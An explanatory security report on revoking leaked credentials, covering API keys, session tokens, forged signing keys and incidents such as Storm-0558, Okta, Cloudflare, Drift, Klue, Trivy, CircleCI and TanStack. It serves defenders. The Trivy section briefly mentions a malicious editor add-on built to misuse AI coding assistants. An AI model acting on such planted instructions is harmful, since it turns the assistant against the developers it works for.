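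AWS's quarantine can restrict some credentials that deleting the key would not. AWS attaches the quarantine to the user, so it should also restrict temporary credentials that depend on that user's permissions. It doesn't restrict those that a thief obtained by assuming a role.

### Which leaks automation misses

Automatic disabling works best if the key has a recognisable format, the leak is in a public place that someone scans, and the issuer acts on reports. An OpenAI key in public GitHub code meets all three conditions.

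Issuers usually don't learn about keys exposed in private places. If GitHub finds a key in a private project that has scanning switched on, it alerts the project's administrators and the person who added the key, who then have to act. GitGuardian found secrets in 32% of the internal projects it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of incidents in 2025 began entirely outside code, in places such as workplace chats and support tickets.

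An intruder can take every secret in a private store without publishing any, and a scanner that searches public code cannot detect such a theft. In October 2025, for example, a criminal group copied 570 gigabytes of data from a private server that Red Hat, a software company, used for consulting work. According to GitGuardian, the data included API keys and database passwords, and the theft affected about 800 organisations.

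Generic passwords are hard to recognise even when they leak publicly. About 45% of the secrets that GitGuardian found in 2025 had no format linking them to a particular service. If one of them is the password to a company's own database, no outside issuer can disable it, so the company has to find the leak and change the password itself.

GitGuardian found thousands of self-hosted code servers and software stores that companies had accidentally left open to the internet. These held 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 worked. Some owners closed public access within weeks but, in several cases, left the exposed credentials active.

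Issuers don't always make reporting easy either. GitLab, another code-sharing service, can revoke its own tokens but has to notify other issuers and let them decide whether to revoke theirs, according to its *Automatic response to leaked secrets*. KeyDrop searches the wider web for exposed API keys and tries to report them to the companies that issued them. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* says the project would work better if more companies made it easy to submit reports. GitHub's revocation service is simple to use because a stranger only has to submit the token. Other issuers could add a similar service without waiting for scanners to cover the rest of the web.

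## Ending sessions and tokens after an identity provider or connected app is breached

A login creates several credentials in different places, unlike an API key, which is a single string that its issuer can switch off if it leaks. Someone who logs in through an identity provider has a session there, another at each service they open, and tokens on their phone. Any apps they have connected to their account hold tokens too. An intruder who copies one of these credentials can use it until somebody revokes it or it expires.

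### Why a password reset may not be enough

A service checks the password only at login. After that, it accepts the session cookie or token it issued, so changing the password doesn't stop an intruder who already has that cookie or token. Many services end their own sessions when a user changes the password, but other services that rely on the same login may not receive notice of the change.

Suppose malware copies the cookies from an accountant's browser on Monday. On Tuesday the IT department resets her password, and the identity provider ends its session with her. The invoicing service has a separate session that lasts two weeks, so the intruder can keep reading invoices until that session expires or someone ends it.

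Some intruders get into accounts without using their passwords. Storm-0558 did this in 2023 by forging tokens with a Microsoft key. US Congressman Don Bacon was one of the victims, and the first warning he noticed was an email prompting him to change his password, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. He changed it, but a new password could not have kept the group out.

### Looked-up and self-contained tokens

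Revoking a token blocks it at the next request if the service looks up each token in the issuer's records, but a service that relies on self-contained tokens will keep accepting a revoked one until it expires.

Looking up a token on every request adds work. A service that handles 10,000 requests a second needs 10,000 lookups a second, and nobody can use it if the issuer's records become unavailable. Saving each answer for five minutes reduces the load, but the service may then keep accepting a token for up to five minutes after it is revoked.

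After hackers attacked its login systems in 2009, Google redesigned them to use tokens that it checks against its records wherever possible, and shortened how long it accepts self-contained tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends such lookups to other cloud companies, but says they can't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins. That seems too strong, because a 2015 OAuth standard lets an outside service ask a token's issuer whether the token is still active, if the issuer supports such checks.

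### How long each remedy leaves the intruder

Suppose an intruder has stolen a refresh token for a mail service that uses self-contained access tokens lasting one hour:

| Time | Event | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The intruder uses the refresh token to get an access token | Read mail until 10:00, then renew |
| 09:20 | The user changes their password, but the issuer leaves existing tokens valid | Read mail until 10:00, then renew |
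| 09:40 | An administrator revokes the refresh token | Read mail until 10:00 |
| 10:00 | The access token expires | Nothing |

Here the intruder kept access for 20 minutes after the revocation. An intruder who had renewed the access token at 09:39 would have kept access until 10:39. An intruder who expects to lose the refresh token can renew the access token every minute, so the administrator should allow for a full hour of access after revocation.

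Shorter access token lifetimes reduce the delay. If tokens last five minutes, the intruder loses access by 09:45. Programs then have to renew their tokens 12 times as often, and a failure at the issuer locks everyone out within five minutes. The administrator still has to revoke the refresh token, because otherwise the intruder can use it to get new access tokens.

Microsoft's login service, Entra, can also notify other services when an administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes a user's tokens. The services then refuse tokens issued before that event, even unexpired ones. Microsoft calls this continuous access evaluation and says a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Because Entra no longer relies on expiry to end access, it lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. Unless both the service and the program connecting to it support this method, the notice has no effect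 and the token works until it expires, after about an hour.

The OpenID Foundation, which publishes login standards, has extended the idea to services run by different companies. Its Shared Signals Framework describes how one company sends security notices to another, and a companion standard defines the notices, including one for a revoked session. The foundation approved the final versions in September 2025, more than a year after the Cyber Safety Review Board had urged cloud companies to adopt the emerging standard. The company that receives a notice decides how to act on it, so the sender can't be sure the session has ended.

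For the administrator who acts at 09:40, the remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Longest delay | Intruder out by |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the password, leaving tokens valid | Until the refresh token expires | Possibly months later |
| Revoke the refresh token, with one-hour access tokens | 60 minutes | 10:40 |
| Revoke the refresh token, with five-minute access tokens | 5 minutes | 09:45 |
| Continuous access evaluation | About 15 minutes | 09:55 |
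| Shared signals between companies | Depends on both companies | Uncertain |
| Look up the token at every use | None | The next request |

### When the intruder has the signing key

These remedies are meant for tokens that the issuer created and the intruder stole. An intruder who has the issuer's signing key can create and sign a new token for any user, with any permissions and expiry date. A service that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept it.

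Revoking tokens doesn't stop an intruder who can forge them. The issuer has no record of a forged token, and if a defender finds and blocks one, the intruder can sign another in less than a second. Short token lifetimes don't help for the same reason. Ending every user's session would inconvenience users without stopping the intruder.

The defender has to make every service that checks tokens stop accepting the stolen key. An issuer usually publishes a list of its current public keys, which services save and use to check signatures. To replace the stolen key, the issuer adds a new key to the list, starts signing with it, and removes the stolen one. A service that has saved the old list may accept forged tokens until it downloads the list again. Removing the stolen key also invalidates every genuine token signed with it, so users may have to log in again.

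Even then, the intruder may have exchanged a forged token for a genuine one. Some services accept a token from the identity provider and issue their own in return. That second token doesn't depend on the stolen key, so the defender has to revoke it separately.

Lookups work much better here, because a forged token doesn't match any record of a token the issuer created.

### How Microsoft shut out Storm-0558

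Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for personal accounts such as Hotmail. A flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens meant the key also worked for company and government mail. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced these keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage that year. Nobody received an alert that an old key was still active. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys.

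The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its analysts had written for unusual mailbox access. The alert used a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. The analysts reported their suspicions to Microsoft on 16 June 2023, about a month after the first known access.

Microsoft first assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens from users' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices on Microsoft's early advice, but the devices turned out to be irrelevant. Microsoft realised on 26 June that the group was signing its own tokens. A defender can revoke a credential without knowing who has it, but needs to know which credential to revoke, and identifying it here took ten days.

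Microsoft (2023) describes blocking the group in four steps:

| Date | Step | Days since the State Department's report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Outlook on the web stops renewing tokens in the way the group had exploited | 10 |
| 27 June | Outlook on the web refuses tokens signed with the stolen key | 11 |
| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key and revokes every other key of that type | 13 |
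| 3 July | Microsoft blocks the key for all affected personal accounts, so tokens already issued stop working | 17 |

The first step dealt with exchanged tokens. The group had used forged tokens to obtain others from Outlook on the web, and could then renew those by presenting an earlier one. The Cyber Safety Review Board gives a different date, 24 June, for the main step, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that Microsoft identified the forgery on 26 June.

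The time from theft to revocation may have been far longer than these dates suggest. Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, so it might have had the key for two years. Microsoft tested 46 hypotheses but never found out how or when the group got the key. In September 2023 it published a post saying the most probable one was that the key had leaked in a file saved when a computer crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but waited until March 2024 to correct the post.

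That uncertainty was a good reason to replace the other keys too, since the group might have copied several. Microsoft issued the replacements from a more isolated system. If it had used the old one, the group might have stolen the new keys in the same way.

Revoking the key also helped the investigation. No Microsoft system still used the key, so anyone who signed a token with it had to be an intruder. Microsoft watched the group try and fail to make new tokens, and used the key's signature to trace what the group had accessed. The group almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that it had no second key.

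The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends replacing signing keys automatically, for example every month, and giving each customer a separate key so that one theft exposes fewer accounts. It also wants cloud companies to link all the tokens that come from one login and show the link in customers' logs, so that a defender who finds one stolen token can trace the others. At least one large cloud company already used each of these measures, which suggests they were practical for Microsoft too.

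### Okta's two rounds of revocation

In autumn 2023 an intruder stole session tokens from Okta, an identity provider, without breaking into its login service. Okta's support staff sometimes asked customers to upload a HAR file, a recording of their browser's traffic, to help find a fault. These files can contain the session token of the administrator who made the recording.

*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that an intruder had access to the support system from 28 September to 17 October and opened files belonging to 134 customers. The intruder used tokens from these files to take over sessions at five of those customers. They got in through an automated account whose password an employee had probably exposed by saving it in a personal Google account.

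Two Okta customers reported suspicious activity, 1Password on 29 September and BeyondTrust on 2 October. Okta investigated for two weeks without noticing the downloads. Its staff were searching the logs for files opened from within a support case, but the intruder had used a separate page that listed all files, which produced a different log entry. They found the downloads after BeyondTrust gave them an IP address the intruder had used.

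On 17 October, Okta disabled the automated account and revoked the session tokens in the files it knew the intruder had opened. The next day, its staff noticed that the logs did not cover the intruder's final hours of access. On 19 October, they found more stolen files and revoked the tokens in them.

An intruder used a stolen token against Cloudflare on 18 October, between the two rounds. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) say in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder took the token from a support ticket and compromised two employees' Okta accounts. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. The token was probably in one of the files that Okta missed at first, though neither company says so.

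Okta then released a feature that makes administrators log in again when their network changes. A thief who uses an administrator's stolen token from another network should have to log in, which they can't do with the token alone. Customers had to turn the feature on themselves.

### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare contained the October attack but then had to replace the thousands of credentials that the Okta breach had exposed, and it missed four. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain that staff left one access token and three automated accounts unchanged because they mistakenly believed nobody was using them.

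Believing the credentials were unused was a poor reason to keep them. If a credential is unused, revoking it breaks nothing, so even a small chance of misuse justifies revoking it. If it is in use, the outage will reveal that. Even if only 2,000 credentials were exposed, Cloudflare had changed 99.8% of them, and the remaining 0.2% were enough to let the intruder in.

The intruder waited almost four weeks before trying the credentials on 14 November. Cloudflare's customer dashboard and Okta both rejected them. The next day the intruder used the token and one of the automated accounts to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database.

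The intruders read 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about 2 million tickets, including some about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. They also viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server they controlled within Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether those copies had left the company, so it assumed they had. Prince and colleagues report that the intruders did not access customers' data or the company's global network.

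The intruder had prepared for revocation. On 16 November they used the automated account to create a new user that looked like an ordinary employee. On 22 November they installed Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Cloudflare had to find each of these separately:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 16:00 | An alert reports that the intruder has added the automated account to a group of administrators |
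| 16:35 | Cloudflare disables the automated account |
| 17:23 | Cloudflare finds and disables the user the intruder created |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 11:59 | Cloudflare removes Sliver |

Cloudflare quickly revoked the stolen account, 35 minutes after the alert. But the user the intruder had created stayed active for another 48 minutes, and the last known activity came about 18 hours after the revocation.

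Cloudflare then replaced all of its production credentials, more than 5,000 of them, whether or not the intruder could have seen them. CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach* reports that Okta responded to Cloudflare's account by pointing out that it had advised customers on 19 October to change their credentials. The advice was sound, and Cloudflare had tried to follow it.

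### Logging out more people than necessary

Okta revoked only the tokens in files that its logs showed the intruder had opened, and the logs were incomplete. It could have revoked the tokens in every recording on the support system. Some administrators would have had to log in again, but Cloudflare's stolen token might have stopped working a day earlier.

Facebook took the broader approach in September 2018. Attackers had collected access tokens by exploiting a flaw in a feature that showed people how their profile appeared to others. Facebook reset the tokens of almost 50 million accounts that it believed the attackers had reached. As a precaution, it also reset those of another 40 million people whose profiles someone had viewed with the feature during the previous year. About 90 million people had to log in again, though they didn't need new passwords.

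Two weeks later Facebook reduced its estimate of the number of stolen tokens to about 30 million, so it had logged out about 60 million people unnecessarily, or two out of three. The decision was still sensible, because logging in again takes most people less than a minute, whereas a thief with the token could use the whole account. If Facebook had waited two weeks for the accurate list, the attackers could have used all 30 million stolen tokens in the meantime.

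Revoking a program's token can be more disruptive than ending a person's session, because nobody is there to log in again. For example, revoking the connection between a company's customer database and its billing software might stop invoices until an administrator reconnects them.

### Connected apps and the Drift breach

Companies connect many outside apps to their customer databases, and each app's supplier keeps a token for every company that uses the app. An intruder who breaks into the supplier can therefore collect tokens for hundreds of companies at once. The companies may notice nothing, because the intruder's requests appear to come from an app they approved.

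Three breaches between August 2025 and June 2026 exposed data that companies kept with Salesforce, which runs customer databases. The first was at Salesloft, which supplies the Drift chatbot. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, without first working out which ones the intruder had used.

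The revocations had covered every customer, but only Drift's connection to Salesforce. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected the two were safe. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used some on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised.

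Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) reports the extortion group's claim to have taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. The number of companies is similar to Google's, but the number of records comes only from the group, which was trying to frighten victims into paying.

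Revoking Drift's tokens ended the downloads, but the data already stolen could still contain working credentials. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests, which companies had stored in Salesforce. The intruder searched the stolen data for Amazon keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. These credentials came from other issuers, so neither Salesforce nor Salesloft could revoke them.

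Every affected company therefore had to search its own data for secrets and have them revoked. Cloudflare (2025) learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after the revocation and 15 days after the campaign began. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. It also warned that the thieves would probably use the stolen data to attack the affected companies' customers.

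### From Drift to Gainsight

In November 2025 Salesforce noticed unusual activity from apps made by Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships. Salesforce dated the intruder's first use of the apps' tokens to 23 October. It revoked all access and refresh tokens for the apps and removed them from its store. Google said the breach might have affected more than 200 companies' Salesforce databases.

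ShinyHunters claimed to have reached 285 databases, and to have broken into Gainsight with secrets stolen in the Drift breach. Gainsight had confirmed in September that it was among the affected Drift customers, so the claim about Gainsight is plausible, but it remains the attackers' own account. If it is true, they used at least one secret stolen in August to get into Gainsight after Salesforce had cut off Drift.

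### Klue

The third breach was at Klue, whose software collects information about its customers' competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says that on 11 June 2026 an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connects Klue to other companies' software. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens.

On 12 June, Salesforce warned Klue about suspicious activity. Klue disabled the GitHub token and replaced its customers' tokens that morning, about a day after the theft began. This was much faster than the response to the thefts through Drift, which took 12 days from the first known thefts, but the intruder's programs had already copied large amounts of data before Klue acted.

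Klue told customers on 12 June that it had deactivated their tokens, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms Impacted by Klue Supply Chain Attack*, though Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the warning to 13 June. Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce disabled Klue's connection on 17 June. That block would have helped if Klue had missed a token or if the intruder could still steal the replacements. CrowdStrike, which investigated for Klue, found no sign of the intruder in Klue's systems after 12 June.

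FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that more than a dozen organisations have confirmed that the breach affected them. They include the password manager LastPass and several security companies. According to RH-ISAC's *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach* (2026), a group calling itself Icarus claimed the theft on 19 June. The group has been trying to extort money from the victims.

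| Supplier | First known theft or activity | Main revocation | Companies' or investigators' count | Attackers' claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | 8 August 2025 | 20 August (email tokens by 28 August) | More than 700 organisations possibly affected | 760 companies |
| Gainsight | 23 October 2025 | November 2025 | More than 200 databases possibly affected | 285 databases |
| Klue | 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | More than a dozen organisations confirmed | Theft of customers' data |

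The counts for Drift and Gainsight include organisations that might have lost data, while the count for Klue includes only those that have confirmed a loss. Klue's smaller count therefore doesn't prove that the faster revocation protected more customers.

Nobody has shown that the Klue breach was part of the same chain of breaches. Microsoft (2026) describes a series of similar campaigns from mid-2025 to mid-2026 that used methods commonly associated with ShinyHunters, but other groups can copy those methods. CrowdStrike could not determine how the intruder obtained Klue's GitHub token.

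Huntress, a security company that lost data in the breach, says the intruder got in with a long-dormant API credential. Klue had created it for a prototype it later abandoned, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). If so, Klue could have revoked it years earlier without disrupting anything, just as Cloudflare could have revoked credentials it thought were unused. Klue has since banned personal access tokens on GitHub and is using credentials that expire automatically.

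## Changing every exposed credential in the right order and checking the result

An intruder who has spent a week inside a company's computers may have copied passwords, API keys, session tokens and private keys from dozens of issuers. The company has to revoke all of these credentials, and the order matters because an intruder with one that still works can sometimes use it to copy the replacements.

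### The procedure

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) gives detailed instructions for removing an intruder. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote it after Russian intelligence hid malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program, and got into several federal agencies. In July 2025, CISA released a more general tool that builds a plan for a particular intrusion and, according to the agency, contains more than 100 separate actions (*Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025). A CISA official quoted by MeriTalk said that organisations had struggled for years to find the right steps and put them in the right order.

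In simplified form, the job has six steps:

1. List every credential that the compromised machines could read.
2. Close the way in.
3. Cut the intruder's access.
4. Revoke all the listed credentials together.
5. Issue replacements from a clean system.
6. Watch for the intruder's return.

The list of credentials to change grows quickly, because one credential can expose others. A stolen laptop password might open a server that stores 40 keys, and one of those keys might open a backup full of passwords. CISA tells agencies to trace these links from the affected server to every system its credentials opened. An agency that can't confirm that all the activity was harmless should assume the intruder has the most powerful administrator credentials on that server.

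NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends that organisations keep automatically updated inventories of their hardware, software and services. A defender who has to find out which systems exist during an incident will probably miss some of the credentials on them.

CISA had the agencies disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days to cut the intruder's access. Its guidance can therefore leave most password changes until the eighth of eleven steps, because the intruder can't use the old passwords from outside while the network is offline. A company that stays online has to revoke much sooner. CISA lets an agency disconnect only the compromised machines and accounts if it can identify all of them with confidence.

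The password for krbtgt, an account on Windows networks, comes near the start of CISA's list. It protects the tickets that let users log in to other machines, so it works much like a signing key. Agencies must reset it twice, waiting for the first reset to finish before starting the second, because Windows also keeps the previous password.

MITRE's *Evict*, part of a catalogue of defensive techniques, lists locking accounts, clearing saved tokens and revoking credentials as separate measures, and a defender may need all three for a single user.

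Administrators should create replacement credentials on a clean system because malware on a compromised machine can copy a new password as soon as they type it. CISA also tells agencies not to discuss their plans on compromised systems, where the intruder might read them.

### How many credentials a defender can afford to miss

Suppose an intruder could read a store of 136 keys, the size of a real store in a case involving AI agents, and staff have a 1% chance of missing each key when they revoke them. The chance that they revoke all 136 is 0.99¹³⁶, or about 25%, so the chance that at least one is missed is about 75%.

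In general, if staff miss each of n credentials independently with probability q,

chance that at least one survives = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance of missing each credential | 10 credentials | 136 credentials | 5,000 credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 13% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 39% |

To keep the chance of missing at least one of 136 keys below 5%, staff would have to miss fewer than about 0.04% of keys on average, or roughly one in 2,650. Few teams working through a list by hand are likely to be that accurate. It's safer to have an issuer revoke every key in an account at once, if it can, because staff have far fewer chances to make a mistake.

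The formula unrealistically assumes that each miss is independent. People tend to overlook a whole system and everything stored on it. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had this problem in May 2026 after malware stole credentials from the machines that build its code. Grafana Labs (2026) says staff quickly replaced a significant number of tokens but missed one, and later found they had wrongly judged one automated process to be unaffected.

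The intruder first used the missed credential 60 hours after the theft, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). About six hours later they began copying the company's code, and eventually took all of it. Grafana's security team learned of this from a ransom demand, and the company refused to pay.

If staff miss keys in groups, the formula overstates the chance that any key survives but understates the damage if one does. Suppose the 136 keys are on eight systems with 17 keys each, and staff have a 1% chance of overlooking each system entirely. The chance that any key survives is then 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8% instead of 75%. But if staff overlook a system, the intruder keeps at least 17 keys. The average number of surviving keys is 1.36 whether staff miss keys one at a time or a whole system at once.

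Forgotten credentials have the opposite effect. If one key isn't on any list, staff will miss it even if they change the other 135 without error. The average chance of missing a key is then below 1%, but the chance that at least one key survives is 100%.

A second check helps only if it can catch mistakes the first one missed. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of keys would together miss 0.01%, which cuts the chance that at least one key is missed from 75% to 1.4%. A second check against the same incomplete list would miss the same unlisted credentials, so it should start from another source, such as the issuers' records of which credentials are still active.

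### Acting at once or watching first

Security agencies have often recommended investigating before acting. In 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly advised collecting evidence first, then taking steps that avoid alerting the intruder (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2020). According to TechTarget, CISA's reasons are that acting too early can destroy evidence in a computer's memory and may prompt the intruder to change methods without leaving the network.

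The argument for acting at once is that the intruder can keep stealing while the defender watches. CISA gave federal agencies up to 90 days after discovering further intruder activity to complete the work. That delay may be tolerable when the intruder is a spy who has already been inside for months, but a criminal can copy a customer database in an afternoon.

Whether to revoke credentials now or investigate further depends on how much the defender expects to learn. Suppose that acting today would leave a 75% chance of missing a credential, that two more days of investigation would cut this to 25%, and that an intruder's return through a missed credential would cost $2 million. The investigation would then reduce the expected loss by 50% × $2 million = $1 million. The defender should wait only if the intruder is likely to do less than $1 million of damage in those two days.

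Defenders can avoid part of this choice by revoking more credentials than they can prove the intruder has, as Facebook did in 2018, because they then have less need to watch the intruder. Disconnecting a compromised machine from the network without switching it off also helps, because it stops remote control of the machine and keeps the evidence in its memory.

Okta investigated for two weeks while its intruder still had access, and Grafana acted immediately but missed a token. Neither company chose to watch a known intruder, so these cases don't settle the dispute. They mostly show how hard it is to find every exposed credential. Against a fast-moving thief, revoking broadly and at once seems the better choice.

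### Trivy's incomplete rotation

Trivy is a free program that checks software for security flaws. Many companies run it automatically on the machines that build their software, and these machines often hold valuable secrets. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automated build system on GitHub and stole a powerful access token.

By 1 March the attackers were using it openly. Snyk reports that the attackers temporarily made Trivy's public code private, deleted many past releases and stole more credentials. They also published a malicious code editor add-on that tried to misuse AI coding assistants on developers' computers. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, disclosed the attack that day and began replacing credentials.

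The credential replacement was incomplete. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that the attackers kept some access through credentials that were still valid. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the official record of the incident, staff did not revoke all the old credentials at once, and the replacement took a few days. During that time the attackers could have used a working token to steal the new secrets. Trivy's team later acknowledged that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

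The attackers returned on 19 March and, at about 17:43 UTC, began replacing the code behind existing version labels of two add-ons that run Trivy automatically. They changed 76 of 77 labels for one add-on and all seven for the other, so projects that used those labels started running malware without changing anything. They also used a stolen automated account to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

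The malware copied passwords, cloud keys and other secrets while Trivy's normal scan still ran and produced the expected results. *Reminder* (2026), from the software-building service CircleCI, describes a customer whose build ran the malicious version of Trivy. The malware stole a temporary Amazon credential, and an intruder used it to get into the customer's cloud systems before the credential expired.

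Aqua Security says the attack was contained at about 20:38 the same evening, three hours after it began. But by its own list of exposure times, version 0.69.4 was available until about 21:42, and one of the add-ons remained dangerous until 05:40 the next morning.

The attackers still had access, or had regained it. At about 16:00 on 22 March, they published two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software. That evening they made some of Aqua Security's internal code public. The company was bringing in outside investigators at the time, and later locked down all the automated accounts and tokens in its open-source organisation.

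The attackers got back in on 19 March, but it is uncertain which credential they used. They may have copied a new one during the slow rotation, as the official record suggests. But Robert (2026) reports that the security company BoostSecurity thought they had very probably reused the token stolen in February. If so, staff had missed the credential they had most reason to revoke. Aqua Security's account fits either explanation, and Robert criticises the company for not disclosing how many credentials it missed or what they were.

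Each credential the team revoked was one fewer for the attackers to use, as long as they hadn't copied its replacement. Robert therefore goes too far in arguing that a botched rotation is worse than none because the community believed for 18 days that the attack was over. The harm came from treating an unfinished rotation as finished.

### How one working credential exposes the new ones

Many companies keep their secrets in one central store, and programs use a credential to fetch the secrets they need. An intruder who has such a credential can fetch them too, including any replacements staff have just added.

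Suppose an intruder has three keys. Keys A and B open customer databases, and key C opens the store where the company keeps all three. Staff replace one key a day, and the intruder checks the store each evening before anyone replaces key C:

| Day | What staff do | Working keys the intruder has that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Revoke A and put a new A in the store | New A, old B, C |
| Tuesday | Revoke B and put a new B in the store | New A, new B, C |
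| Wednesday | Revoke C and issue a new C | New A, new B |

By Wednesday staff have revoked every key on their list, but the intruder can still open both databases. If staff had revoked all three keys on Monday before adding any replacements to the store, the intruder would have had no working key. The programs that use the databases would also have stopped until their new keys were ready.

If the company can't tolerate that outage, it should at least revoke key C first, along with any other credential that can read the store or create new keys. For a leaked key, Google Cloud advises installing the new key everywhere before disabling the old one. This suits a single key that doesn't give access to anything else, but it is dangerous if the intruder can read the place where the new key is stored.

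An intruder who can change the instructions for an automated build can have the build machine fetch secrets from the store and send them out, even without direct access to the store. The defender therefore has to stop unauthorised changes to the build before giving it new secrets.

### CircleCI's instruction to change everything

CircleCI had a similar problem in January 2023, but most of the exposed credentials belonged to its customers, who store keys with the company so that it can build and test their software automatically.

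According to CircleCI (2023), malware on an engineer's laptop stole a login session on 16 December 2022. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because the engineer had already logged in. On 22 December the intruder copied customers' keys, tokens and other secrets. The data was encrypted, but the intruder also took encryption keys from a running program.

A customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December. Two days later CircleCI started replacing every customer's GitHub token, before it knew whether the theft had affected anyone else. GitHub's limits on the number of requests slowed the work, which took just over a week. By 4 January the company understood how the intruder had got in, and it moved much faster:

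| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January, 16:35 | Ends the engineer's access |
| 18:30 | Ends nearly all employees' access to the main systems |
| 22:30 | Finishes replacing all the servers the intruder might have reached |
| 5 January, 02:30 | Tells customers |
| 03:26 | Revokes all tokens that customers' projects use to access CircleCI |
| 6 January, 05:00 | Revokes all personal tokens created before 5 January |
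| 7 January, 07:30 | Finishes replacing customers' GitHub tokens |

From 4 January, CircleCI's response was close to the recommended order. It replaced its servers before asking customers for new secrets, so those secrets went into a clean system. If it had asked a day earlier, the intruder might have copied the new secrets too.

CircleCI's email told customers to replace "any and all secrets" they had stored with the company, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach* (2023) reports. This made a great deal of work for customers, including many whose secrets the intruder never used. But the intruder had taken secrets from a shared system, and CircleCI couldn't see what happened to them elsewhere. If the intruder used a key to a customer's Amazon account, for example, the traces would be only in that customer's Amazon records.

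The broad instruction was sensible for that reason, although it came almost two weeks after the theft. CircleCI also released a program that listed a customer's stored secrets, and a way to check when some of them had last changed. When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to their other systems. The true number may be higher, because some customers may not have noticed or reported such access.

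CircleCI's email advised customers to search their records from 21 December, but the later report moved the starting date back to 16 December. Customers who had followed the email needed to search again.

### Malware that deletes files after a revocation

In May 2026 an attack on TanStack, a popular collection of free tools for building websites, made revoking credentials risky. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Replacing TanStack's stored publishing keys beforehand wouldn't have prevented this, because the attackers planted code in the project's automated build and published the packages with a temporary login token from the build machine's memory.

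The malware collected credentials on each infected computer and left a program running in the background. Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) explains that this program used the stolen GitHub token once a minute. If GitHub refused the token, the program deleted everything in the user's home folder, where most people keep their documents and code. A developer who revoked the token as soon as they heard of the attack could lose their files within about a minute.

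Early advice did not account for this trap. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) repeated a security company's recommendation to replace all secrets immediately, with GitHub tokens near the top of the list. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), someone published the malware's code the day after the attack, so other criminals could copy the trap.

A worm that spread through other JavaScript packages in August 2026 set a similar trap. Marinho (2026) explains in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that when the token failed, the worm ran whatever instructions the attacker had supplied. The attacker could change those instructions remotely, so a defender couldn't know whether revoking the token would delete files, reinstall the malware or do nothing.

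Marinho recommends a different order for infected machines:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on.
2. Save the evidence, since the background program deletes itself after about a day.
3. Remove the malware, including files that would start it again.
4. Revoke the stolen credentials and issue new ones.
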